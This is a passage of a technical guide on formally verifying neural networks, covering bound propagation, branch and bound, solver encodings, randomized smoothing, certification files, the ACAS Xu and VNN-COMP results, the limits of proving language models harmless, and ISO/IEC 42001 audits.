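In a deeper network, the tool starts with the formula for the output and works backwards. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight in the current formula is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative. It continues until the formula contains only the inputs. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as one backward pass in ordinary training.

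Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. For the minimum of y in the small network, α = 1 gives y ≥ 2x1 ≥ −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks three methods from fastest and loosest to slowest and tightest: interval bounds, DeepPoly (which makes a single backward pass) and α-CROWN.

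### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation cannot settle whether y ≤ 2.5, because the tightest upper bound it gives is 3. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, splitting a case further only if its bound is still too loose.

Suppose the tool splits on the sign of z1. If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and the relaxation of h2 gives y ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 ≤ 2, which proves the requirement for that case. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2 and the upper limit on y is 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the tool splits this case again on the sign of z2.

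| Case | Formula for y or its limit | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | y = 2x1 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 | 2 |

The three cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2, and y ≤ 2.5 is true. The input (1, 0) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = 2, so 2 is the exact maximum. The same input refutes y ≤ 1.5. The tool needed only three cases, although two neurons have four combinations of signs. In a large network, whether a proof is feasible depends on reducing the number of cases in this way.

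A tool can also split the inputs. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives y ≤ 4/3 on the left half and y ≤ 8/3 on the right. Cutting the right half again at x1 = 0.5 gives limits of 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves y ≤ 2.5. Cutting first at x2 = 0 would be worse, because the limit is 8/3 on both halves and the tool would have two pieces left to work on instead of one. A common rule is to multiply each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then cut the input with the largest result. In x1 + 2 the coefficient of x2 is zero, so the tool would cut x1.

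In practice, a tool looks for a counterexample before it tries to prove the requirement. The standard search, projected gradient descent, starts from many inputs, repeatedly moves each one in the direction that brings the output closer to violating the requirement, and returns it to the domain whenever it leaves. If the search fails, the tool computes linear bounds over the whole domain. If those bounds don't prove the requirement, it splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one. Modern tools bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

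### Exact encodings

An assessor can use a general-purpose SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold together. The assessor writes the network as such conditions, with each ReLU expressed as "if z ≥ 0 then h = z, else h = 0", and adds the condition that the requirement is violated. The solver then either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists.

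Mixed-integer programming solvers find the maximum of a quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. For the neurons in the small network, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

With a = 1 the conditions force h = z, and with a = 0 they force h = 0. The solver then finds that y is at most 2. The 2 in the conditions is the limit on the size of z, so good interval or linear bounds on z make the encoding tighter.

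If the variable a can also take fractional values, adding the last two conditions gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ 0.5z + 1, which is the upper line from linear relaxation. The exact and approximate methods therefore differ only in whether a has to be a whole number. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) notes that instead of solving these linear programs for every neuron, most verifiers use bound propagation, which takes less computation.

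General-purpose solvers perform poorly on networks with many ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear problems, to handle ReLUs directly. The algorithm lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then tries to repair the violation. It splits the problem into the neuron's active and inactive cases only after several repairs have failed. It solved all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour limit, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved three and none of the four SMT solvers solved more than two.

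### Soundness, completeness and NP-completeness

A method is sound if every proof it reports is valid and every counterexample it reports breaks the requirement. It is complete if, with enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, so they can fail to prove a requirement that the network meets, such as y ≤ 2.5.

Splitting on neurons is complete for ReLU networks if the tool solves each final case exactly. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each combination leaves a linear problem.

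Splitting on inputs can run forever when the network's maximum output exactly equals the required limit. In the small network, it brings the computed upper bound arbitrarily close to 2 but never proves y ≤ 2. Any piece that contains the corner (1, 1) also contains inputs on both sides of z2 = 0, so the relaxation there always overshoots slightly. Splitting on neurons proved y ≤ 2 with three cases. An engineer who plans to split inputs should therefore try to prove a limit slightly above the network's true maximum.

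For a certificate, soundness matters more than completeness. The scoring rules of the annual competition for verification tools reflect this priority, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for an inconclusive one and minus 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Complete verification is computationally hard. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in the class NP because a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they encoded 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a network.

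A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false makes them all hold. Let true be 1 and false be 0, so that "not c" is 1 − c. A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 when two or three terms are true. The network adds the values of all n clauses, and its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

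The argument works only if each input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can usually take any value in between. Katz and colleagues add neurons to rule out those values, but the condition as printed holds for every x from 0 to 1, so it rules out none of them. This can be fixed by requiring ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) to equal 0.5 for each input x, which happens only when x is 0 or 1.

NP-completeness describes how hard verification can be in the worst case. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 10⁹⁰ combinations of signs, but on aircraft networks of that size, Katz and colleagues often needed to consider both signs separately for only about a tenth of the neurons.

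A certifier needs only one input to show that a neural network fails a requirement, but showing that the network meets it may take a list of every case the verification tool had to consider, and that list can be enormous.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the number of inputs, the number of unstable neurons and the kind of operations in the network.

| What the assessor has to verify | Method to try first | Reason |
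|---|---|---|
| A small ReLU network | Exact encoding, with linear bounds computed beforehand | The solver can afford to settle every unstable neuron |
| A network with few inputs, such as five sensor readings | Linear relaxation, splitting inputs | A few cuts per input shrink the pieces quickly |
| A ReLU image classifier | Linear relaxation on a graphics processor, splitting neurons | One cut for each of 3,000 pixels would already give 2³⁰⁰⁰ pieces |
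| A binarized network, whose neurons output only two values | Boolean satisfiability solver | A logical formula can represent the network exactly |
| A transformer, the design behind language models | Linear relaxation with extra rules for its attention layers | Attention multiplies varying quantities together, which a ReLU encoding cannot express |
| A controller over many steps | Reachability analysis | The requirement concerns sequences of states |

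Reachability analysis applies the same bounds repeatedly. The tool computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, uses that set as the starting point for the next step, and checks each set against the failure states. The sets are slightly too big, and the excess accumulates, so a proof may succeed over 10 steps but fail over 100.

Existing tools combine these methods. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks and bound propagation with splitting for the rest. PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool can verify it.

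A newcomer could begin with SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that needs no commercial licence. It searches for counterexamples, then tries linear relaxation without splitting. If it settles most of the queries, the assessor can use heavier tools only for the rest.

The assessor should also check whether a tool's "unsat" result is a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe one tool, SobolBox, that estimates the output range from sampled inputs. Its counterexamples are genuine, but its "unsat" results are well-informed guesses. Two other tools offer a mode that scales to larger networks and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Neither kind of "unsat" result is a proof, and a certificate shouldn't describe it as one.

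### When the result is inconclusive

A tool that runs out of time has not shown whether the network is safe. The assessor should record the result as inconclusive, and a requirement that needs a proof remains unmet.

More time, tighter bounds or a different splitting rule may settle the pieces that remain open. The assessor can also search those pieces closely for counterexamples, which are often easier to find in a small piece. Another tool may succeed if the first one fails.

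A valid proof found on the tenth attempt is as good as one found on the first, whereas repeating a statistical test until it passes weakens the evidence.

A partial result can be useful too. After the first cut at x1 = 0, the tool had proved y ≤ 2.5 for every input with x1 ≤ 0 but had reached no conclusion for the rest. If the product can be restricted to inputs with x1 ≤ 0, the proof covers every input it will receive.

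If a proof fails, the assessor can try to prove a weaker requirement. ISO/IEC allow an open-ended form of stability, in which the assessor looks for the largest domain on which the network is stable. For example, the assessor might prove robustness to input changes of up to ε = 0.01, fail to prove it at 0.02 and then try 0.015. The certificate should state the value proved. If the buyer's contract specifies 0.02, a proof at 0.015 doesn't satisfy it, and only the buyer can decide whether to accept the lower value.

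### Training a network to be verifiable

Some networks are hard to verify because of how their developers trained them. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each example, while certified training reduces an upper limit on its error over a box of inputs around each example.

The training program computes bounds on the scores over the box. It takes the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bounds for the others, and adjusts the weights as if these were the network's actual scores. If the correct label still has the highest score, the bounds prove local robustness for that example. The program can train on the bounds because bound propagation is differentiable, as Li and colleagues point out, so it can calculate how a small change in each weight would move them. Developers often use interval bounds, which are quick enough to recompute at every step, and start with a small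 ε that they gradually increase.

Certified training tends to produce fewer unstable neurons, so there are fewer to split. If each neuron in the small network had a bias of 2, z1 and z2 would lie between 0 and 4, and both neurons would be active for every input. Linear relaxation would then be exact, with no splitting. But the network would compute y = 2x1 + 4, which ignores x2. A network with no unstable neurons on a region can only compute a linear function there, so certified training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. The X-ray firm would have to repeat its sensitivity test on the retrained network.

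Li and colleagues also describe a training loop that uses counterexamples. The developer trains the network, searches for inputs that break the requirement, adds them to the training data and trains again. When the search finds no more, the developer still needs a verifier to prove that none are left.

### Randomized smoothing

Some networks are too large for any of these methods. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for them using only their outputs, but the guarantee is probabilistic.

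The method replaces the network with a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then the vote cannot change for any input within the distance

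R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that a small shift of the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The label loses its share fastest if the boundary between labels is a flat plane, and even then the share falls to one half only at distance R.

Nobody can try every noisy copy, so the assessor estimates p from a sample. They use one batch of copies to pick the label and a fresh batch to estimate its share. If all 1,000 copies in the second batch get that label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and for σ = 0.25 the distance R is 0.62. If the second batch has 10,000 copies and all get that label, R rises only to 0.80.

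These distances allow only small changes to each pixel. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel in a 224 by 224 greyscale image by 0.01 gives a distance of 2.24. A guarantee of 0.62 therefore covers a change of only about 0.28% to every pixel. To reach the 1% requirement with 1,000 copies, σ would have to be about 0.9 on the same scale, and noise that strong would obscure the image.

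The confidence level applies to each image separately. Among 1,000 images guaranteed at 99.9% confidence, about one guarantee could be wrong, and repeated attempts on the same image raise the risk. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so it does not cover a hospital that runs the original network once per patient.

### The certification file

A second assessor should be able to repeat the verification from the file alone. It should contain:

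- the network file exactly as the firm deploys it, with a checksum to identify it
- the specification, both as the file the tool read and in plain language, with the reason for each number such as ε
- the tool's name and exact version, its settings, its time limit and any outside solver it calls
- the hardware and the number format the tool used
- the result for every query, including counterexamples and inconclusive results
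- a proof certificate, where the tool can produce one, and the name and version of the program that checks it.

Networks for verification are usually in a format called ONNX, whose definition changes between versions. Roy and colleagues therefore stress that the record should give both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, which people sometimes leave out. They also warn that, because version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network, assessors with a requirement about two networks had to merge them and verify a file that nobody deployed. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query and makes the user declare the number format of each.

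The second assessor can easily check a counterexample by confirming that the input lies in the domain, running the network on it and seeing whether the output violates the requirement. Different software can round differently, so the 2026 competition fixed the exact version of the program that ran the networks. The file should also name the program and version used.

An "unsat" answer is harder to check, which is why proof certificates exist. For y ≤ 2.5 in the small network, the certificate would list the three cases and, for each, the numbers by which to multiply the known conditions to reach a contradiction. When both neurons are active, y = 2x1 and x1 ≤ 1. Multiplying the second condition by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the certificate for this case needs to contain little more than the number 2. The checking program only has to multiply, add and confirm that the cases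 cover every possibility, so it can be far shorter and simpler than the verifier.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built PICID, a verifier that writes such certificates in Alethe, a standard format for solvers' proofs, so that an independent program can check them with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of its proofs passed. On one query the verifier gave a wrong answer, and the proof showed which steps might have caused it. PICID handles only ReLU networks. Its certificates don't cover the preliminary step in which it simplifies the problem, so an assessor has to examine that step separately.

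Only a few verifiers produce proofs. One obstacle is the size of the proofs, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces by removing intermediate results that the final proof doesn't use. *TorchLean* (2026) offers a way to use fast verifiers that nobody has checked. It treats their output as untrusted and uses a small program in the proof assistant Lean to check the bounds they export.

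Without a certificate, the assessor has to trust the verifier's code, which can be hard to justify. An AI coding agent took two months to write Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. The certification body should therefore rerun the queries itself and repeat them with a second tool that shares little code with the first. SuperSimple would be a poor second check on α,β-CROWN, for example, because both compute their bounds with the same software library.

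## What a proof covers and what it leaves out

Engineers have proved useful facts about real neural networks, mostly small ones with a few precisely measured inputs. The best-known example is a set of networks for avoiding midair collisions.

### The ACAS Xu networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. Engineers developed ACAS X to improve on it, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

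The original design looked up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. That network takes five numbers (the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and both speeds) and scores the five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers.

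Earlier certification work relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulations can miss a wrong advisory for an input that lies between two tested inputs, so in 2017 Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten requirements.

| Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
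| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| 3 and 4. In two situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within one region, such as "strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved, for one network each |
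| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | Timed out on the one network checked |
| 8. With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for the one network checked |

The proofs for requirement 1 took more than four and a half days of computing. The 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, used the same ten requirements and applied the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. Three tools solved every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query, including those that Reluplex had not solved.

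Each of these proofs concerns a single advisory. Whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision also depends on how fast it turns, what the other aircraft does, whether the sensors are right, and whether the surrounding code picks the correct network from the 45.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks, in 24 sets. Each wrong answer carried a penalty of 150 points, enough to cancel 15 right ones. Ladner and colleagues, who ran the competition, scaled the scores so that every set counted equally.

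| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Share solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 93.8% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92.1% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79.4% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78.2% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59.0% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46.0% | 14 |

The winner's answers comprised 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

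A firm shouldn't expect a 94% success rate on its own network. Almost a third of the queries concerned tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved all of those. The winner solved 38 of 60 queries in a set about image classifiers, which included 36 that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve or taken more than 100 seconds to solve.

The developer of that set also measured the share of test images for which robustness can be proved, which is more useful to a buyer than the ranking. The classifiers had gone through certified training, which makes a network easier to verify. When each pixel could change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the best classifier was provably correct and robust on 66% of test images. It classified 84% of unaltered images correctly. With changes of up to 8 steps, the best figure for provable robustness was 35%.

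The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for it. Some of them covered changes to a single pixel and others covered changes to all 150,528 values in the image, so the size of the network is a poor measure of how strong the result is.

Transformers are still much harder to verify. The competition included 200 queries about two vision transformers, each with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, whereas commercial language models have billions. The networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and the requirement allowed a change of only 1 step in 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200. The set excluded images that simpler methods could already settle, so the tools would do better on a random selection.

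*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same tool won in 2025, solving 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95.4%. Only seven tools were ranked that year. The winner's share fell in 2026 mainly because harder sets, such as the vision transformers, moved from a secondary track to the main one. The winner's total rose from 129 to 160 out of 200 on one set of image classifiers used in both years, and fell from 125 to 123 on the vision transformers.

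### Errors in the tool

Verification tools can have bugs. Agate, which came last in 2026, gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. False proofs are more worrying because they go unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample the tool missed.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than its nearest rival, and received full marks. ACT may have a better method, but the benchmark's proposers had removed every image for which a standard search found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. A certification body should not accept the 77 extra proofs unless a second tool confirms them or they come with a proof certificate.

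Some of the competition's sets test the tools themselves. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and SuperSimple got 14 penalties on it. Another, SoundnessBench, includes counterexamples that its designers planted where standard searches are unlikely to find them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN got its only penalty on that set.

An AI coding agent wrote the verifier Vibecheck, which received no penalties in the competition's main track. One competition is limited evidence, but a certification body has no obvious reason to trust a verifier more because people wrote it.

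### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. A network that adds two inputs could therefore exceed a limit of 0.3 despite a correct proof that it can't do so with exact numbers.

The verifier may also round its calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations from the originals if it passed one millionth. They acknowledged that these checks raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee them.

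In 2025 the competition's organisers found that the same counterexample could break a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the main track twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. With the tolerance, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox, whose reported proofs are only well-informed guesses, accounted for 437 of the 495. On one set of 200 queries, NNV reported 190 proofs and came first without the tolerance. With it, 19 of those proofs counted as errors and NNV came last.

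Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for counterexamples in 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the specified domain, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output clearly breaks the requirement, the counterexample counts and the organisers penalise any tool that claimed a proof. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it gets full points, but the rival proof stands.

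Suppose a network's output must stay below 2.5. An input that gives 2.50001 violates the requirement, and the competition also awards points for an input that gives 2.49995, even though that output meets it. Accepting near misses is a sensible compromise for a competition, but the organisers' software rounds too, so its results can't settle what the network would do with exact arithmetic or on another chip.

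A certifier can avoid most of these disputes by asking for a margin. If the output must stay below 2.5, the assessor proves that it stays below 2.499, and the engineers show separately that rounding on the actual device never shifts it by more than 0.001. Some tools can account for rounding themselves. PyRAT's developers say it does so when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for its faster mode on a graphics chip.

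### Requirements that miss the point

Thirty-five ACAS Xu networks failed requirement 2, but the engineers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The requirement had not accounted for the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Because of this bias, they may advise a turning aircraft to keep turning even when the other aircraft is far away.

The engineers found that mistake because the tool gave them counterexamples. If a requirement is too weak, the tool reports a proof and nobody has a reason to look again. The 2026 competition added 50 queries about whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four tools refuted all 50. The failures may be harmless, but none of the original ten requirements would have revealed them.

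A useful way to test a specification is to build a network that does something clearly unacceptable and run the verifier on it. If the verifier still reports a proof, the specification does not rule out that behaviour.

The domain can also be wrong. A requirement may be sensible and the proof valid, but for inputs the system will rarely meet. The competition has several examples:

- **Camera movement.** α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 queries about whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves. The movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree.
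- **Power grids.** One set varies the demand for electricity around a realistic starting point to see whether a network's predictions break the grid's limits. The proposers note that these variations don't exactly match physical laws.
- **Aircraft taxiing.** A controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. To make the inputs manageable, researchers attached a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries. The results cover the images that the generator can produce, which may leave out rain on the lens.

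Sometimes the network in the proof isn't the one in the product. Some databases use a tree of small networks to find records, and the verification tools couldn't handle the switch from one network to another. The researchers who proposed the benchmark set trained a single larger network to do the same job and used that in the competition between tools. The larger network is fine for comparing tools, but a certificate based on it wouldn't cover the tree of networks that the databases use.

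### Why nobody can prove that a chatbot is harmless

To verify that a language model is harmless, someone would have to write a formula that takes any prompt and answer and returns "harmful" or "not harmful". No accepted formula exists. A list of banned phrases misses paraphrases. A second model could classify the answers, but then the proof would show only that the first model never produces an answer the second classifies as harmful, and the second model makes mistakes.

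Harm also depends on what people do with the text. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a common drug, but a poisoner could use the same information to kill someone. Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. An answer could end up in a private email or a political speech, and even a genuine photograph taken out of context can mislead people.

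"Honest" is no easier to define. A false statement can be an honest mistake, so a definition has to compare a model's statements with its beliefs. Researchers have no accepted way to read those beliefs from the model's parameters.

The usual fallback for images, robustness to small changes, doesn't work as well for text. A stop sign is still recognizable if every pixel is 1% brighter, but adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Checking every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten pieces.

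Researchers have therefore verified parts of language systems. The safeNLP set, used in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions, covers two small classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical queries. The researchers made variants of each sentence with typos, changed words and paraphrases. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box containing the 30-number versions of these lists. The classifier must give the right label at every point in the box.

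In 2026 the winner settled all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. The classifiers therefore failed 61% of the queries, although their developers had trained them to resist such variation. Some of these failures may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to a real sentence. But a paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and the proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT.

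Such a classifier could still be useful, because a company could place it in front of a chatbot and have ordinary code reply "I am an AI system" whenever it detects the question. Verifying the chatbot itself is a much larger problem. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, which aims at large GPT models, but the language task in their own competition still used classifiers with 4,000 parameters.

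### Proofs about the surrounding software

Proofs about ordinary software are much more mature than proofs about neural networks. A programmer can say what each function in a program is supposed to do, and can rewrite a function to make its proof easier, but nobody can say what a single parameter in a neural network is supposed to do.

Many safety requirements for AI products concern this ordinary code. Suppose a company lets an AI agent prepare payments and wants a person to approve each one. The program must never send a payment without a valid approval record. A proof of this requirement can assume that the model may output any text at all, so it doesn't depend on how the model works and remains valid when the company installs a new model. It doesn't show that the person reads the request before approving it, or that the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

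Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to rule out certain internal faults in the lander's software. This did not guarantee a successful landing, or even that the software would behave correctly on a computer with a defective transistor. About half of Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

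The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labor it takes. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel with roughly 9,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI can now write much of such a proof, and its mistakes matter less here than in most work because a small checking program accepts only valid steps. Failed attempts do little harm if a later one passes.

People still have to check the statement being proved. An AI system that writes a program to sort a list might prove that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement, so the specification has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. A company that lets AI write the code, the specification and the proof should therefore have someone independent read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the other two.

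In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for safer AI, proposes that people have a powerful neural network write a program to do the job, then verify and run that program instead of deploying the network directly. Tegmark's group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were testing their tools on the messaging app Signal.

Using AI to build verified software seems promising for tasks that a conventional program can do well, such as controlling a rocket. It helps less with reading chest X-rays, a task people gave to neural networks because they couldn't write a good program for it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes the idea but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. One reason is that a developer that gave up generally capable AI for verified programs would lose out to competitors that didn't.

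### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want proofs that cover an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues set out the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

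The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but where it is uncertain, it should include everything that might happen.

Predicting where a warehouse worker will walk is hard, but a robot's world model can instead allow the worker to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The specification requires the robot to have stopped before anyone can touch it, and the verifier checks that the robot's controller always brakes in time. The drawbacks are that the robot will stop more often than it needs to, and that the guarantee fails if somebody runs at 5 metres per second.

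Dickson doubts that this approach can provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols, which can only approximate the physical world. Despite years of investment, self-driving cars still don't come with a proof that they won't crash. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered viruses, involve human bodies. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model of the body would need data about the body's initial state, and a project at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain.

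Hatfield-Dodds is just as sceptical about the biology, and estimates that predicting harm from DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dickson was attacking claims the post's targets didn't make. The commenter argued that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and also mentioned computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside an approved location. The commenter thought Dickson's criticism of the bolder claims by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro was partly fair, but that Dickson was wrong to treat the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as much the same.

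The narrower claims look achievable, at least for the software. An engineer can prove that a synthesiser's program rejects every sequence on a list. But the list won't include a virus that nobody has designed yet, and somebody could replace the machine's control board. So Dickson's objection still applies to the broad promise that a machine's products will be harmless.

Dickson also expected that advances in AI would not help much until it was too late. That now looks too pessimistic about the work of producing proofs and tools, given how well the AI-written Vibecheck did in the competition. But a better verifier does not make the world model more accurate. A certifier who receives a "guaranteed safe" claim should treat each assumption in the world model, such as the 3 metres per second, as a claim that needs its own evidence.

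### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators already accept proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a supplement to the industry's software standard DO-178C, lets a manufacturer replace some tests with formal methods. The manufacturer still has to run tests on the actual aircraft computer.

Practice is less settled for machine learning. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence that a developer trained and checked a model properly. In 2023 it published a joint study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods to produce such evidence. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning treats formal methods as one optional way to show that a trained model is stable and robust.

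Collins Aerospace has contributed a realistic example to the competition. Its networks estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, based on a series of sensor readings. An airline could use the estimate to schedule maintenance, and pilots could eventually see it in flight. The requirements come in three forms:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays within a set range when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
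- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when a reading steadily rises or falls. More vibration, for example, should not lengthen the predicted life of a bearing.
- **If-then rules:** whenever the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

These are good candidates for formal evidence because engineers understand the readings and can say what a reasonable answer looks like. Collins describes such checks as a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions, which matters for approval of safety-critical equipment. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. For each counterexample, a manufacturer seeking approval would have to correct the network or persuade the regulator that the requirement was too strict.

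## How to audit an organisation's management of AI

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks whether an organisation manages its AI work as the standard requires, whereas a proof or a test result applies to one version of a system. The certification body must follow the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additional rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 checklist from India's accreditation body, contains most of the text of both.

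The firm that sells chest X-ray software can serve as the example again. Its details below are invented, but the rules are real.

### Application and scope

The firm tells the certification body what it wants to certify, where it operates, which processes it outsources, and whether a consultant helped with its management system. The body then checks that it has auditors who understand the work, in this case medical imaging. If it turns the firm down, it has to explain why.

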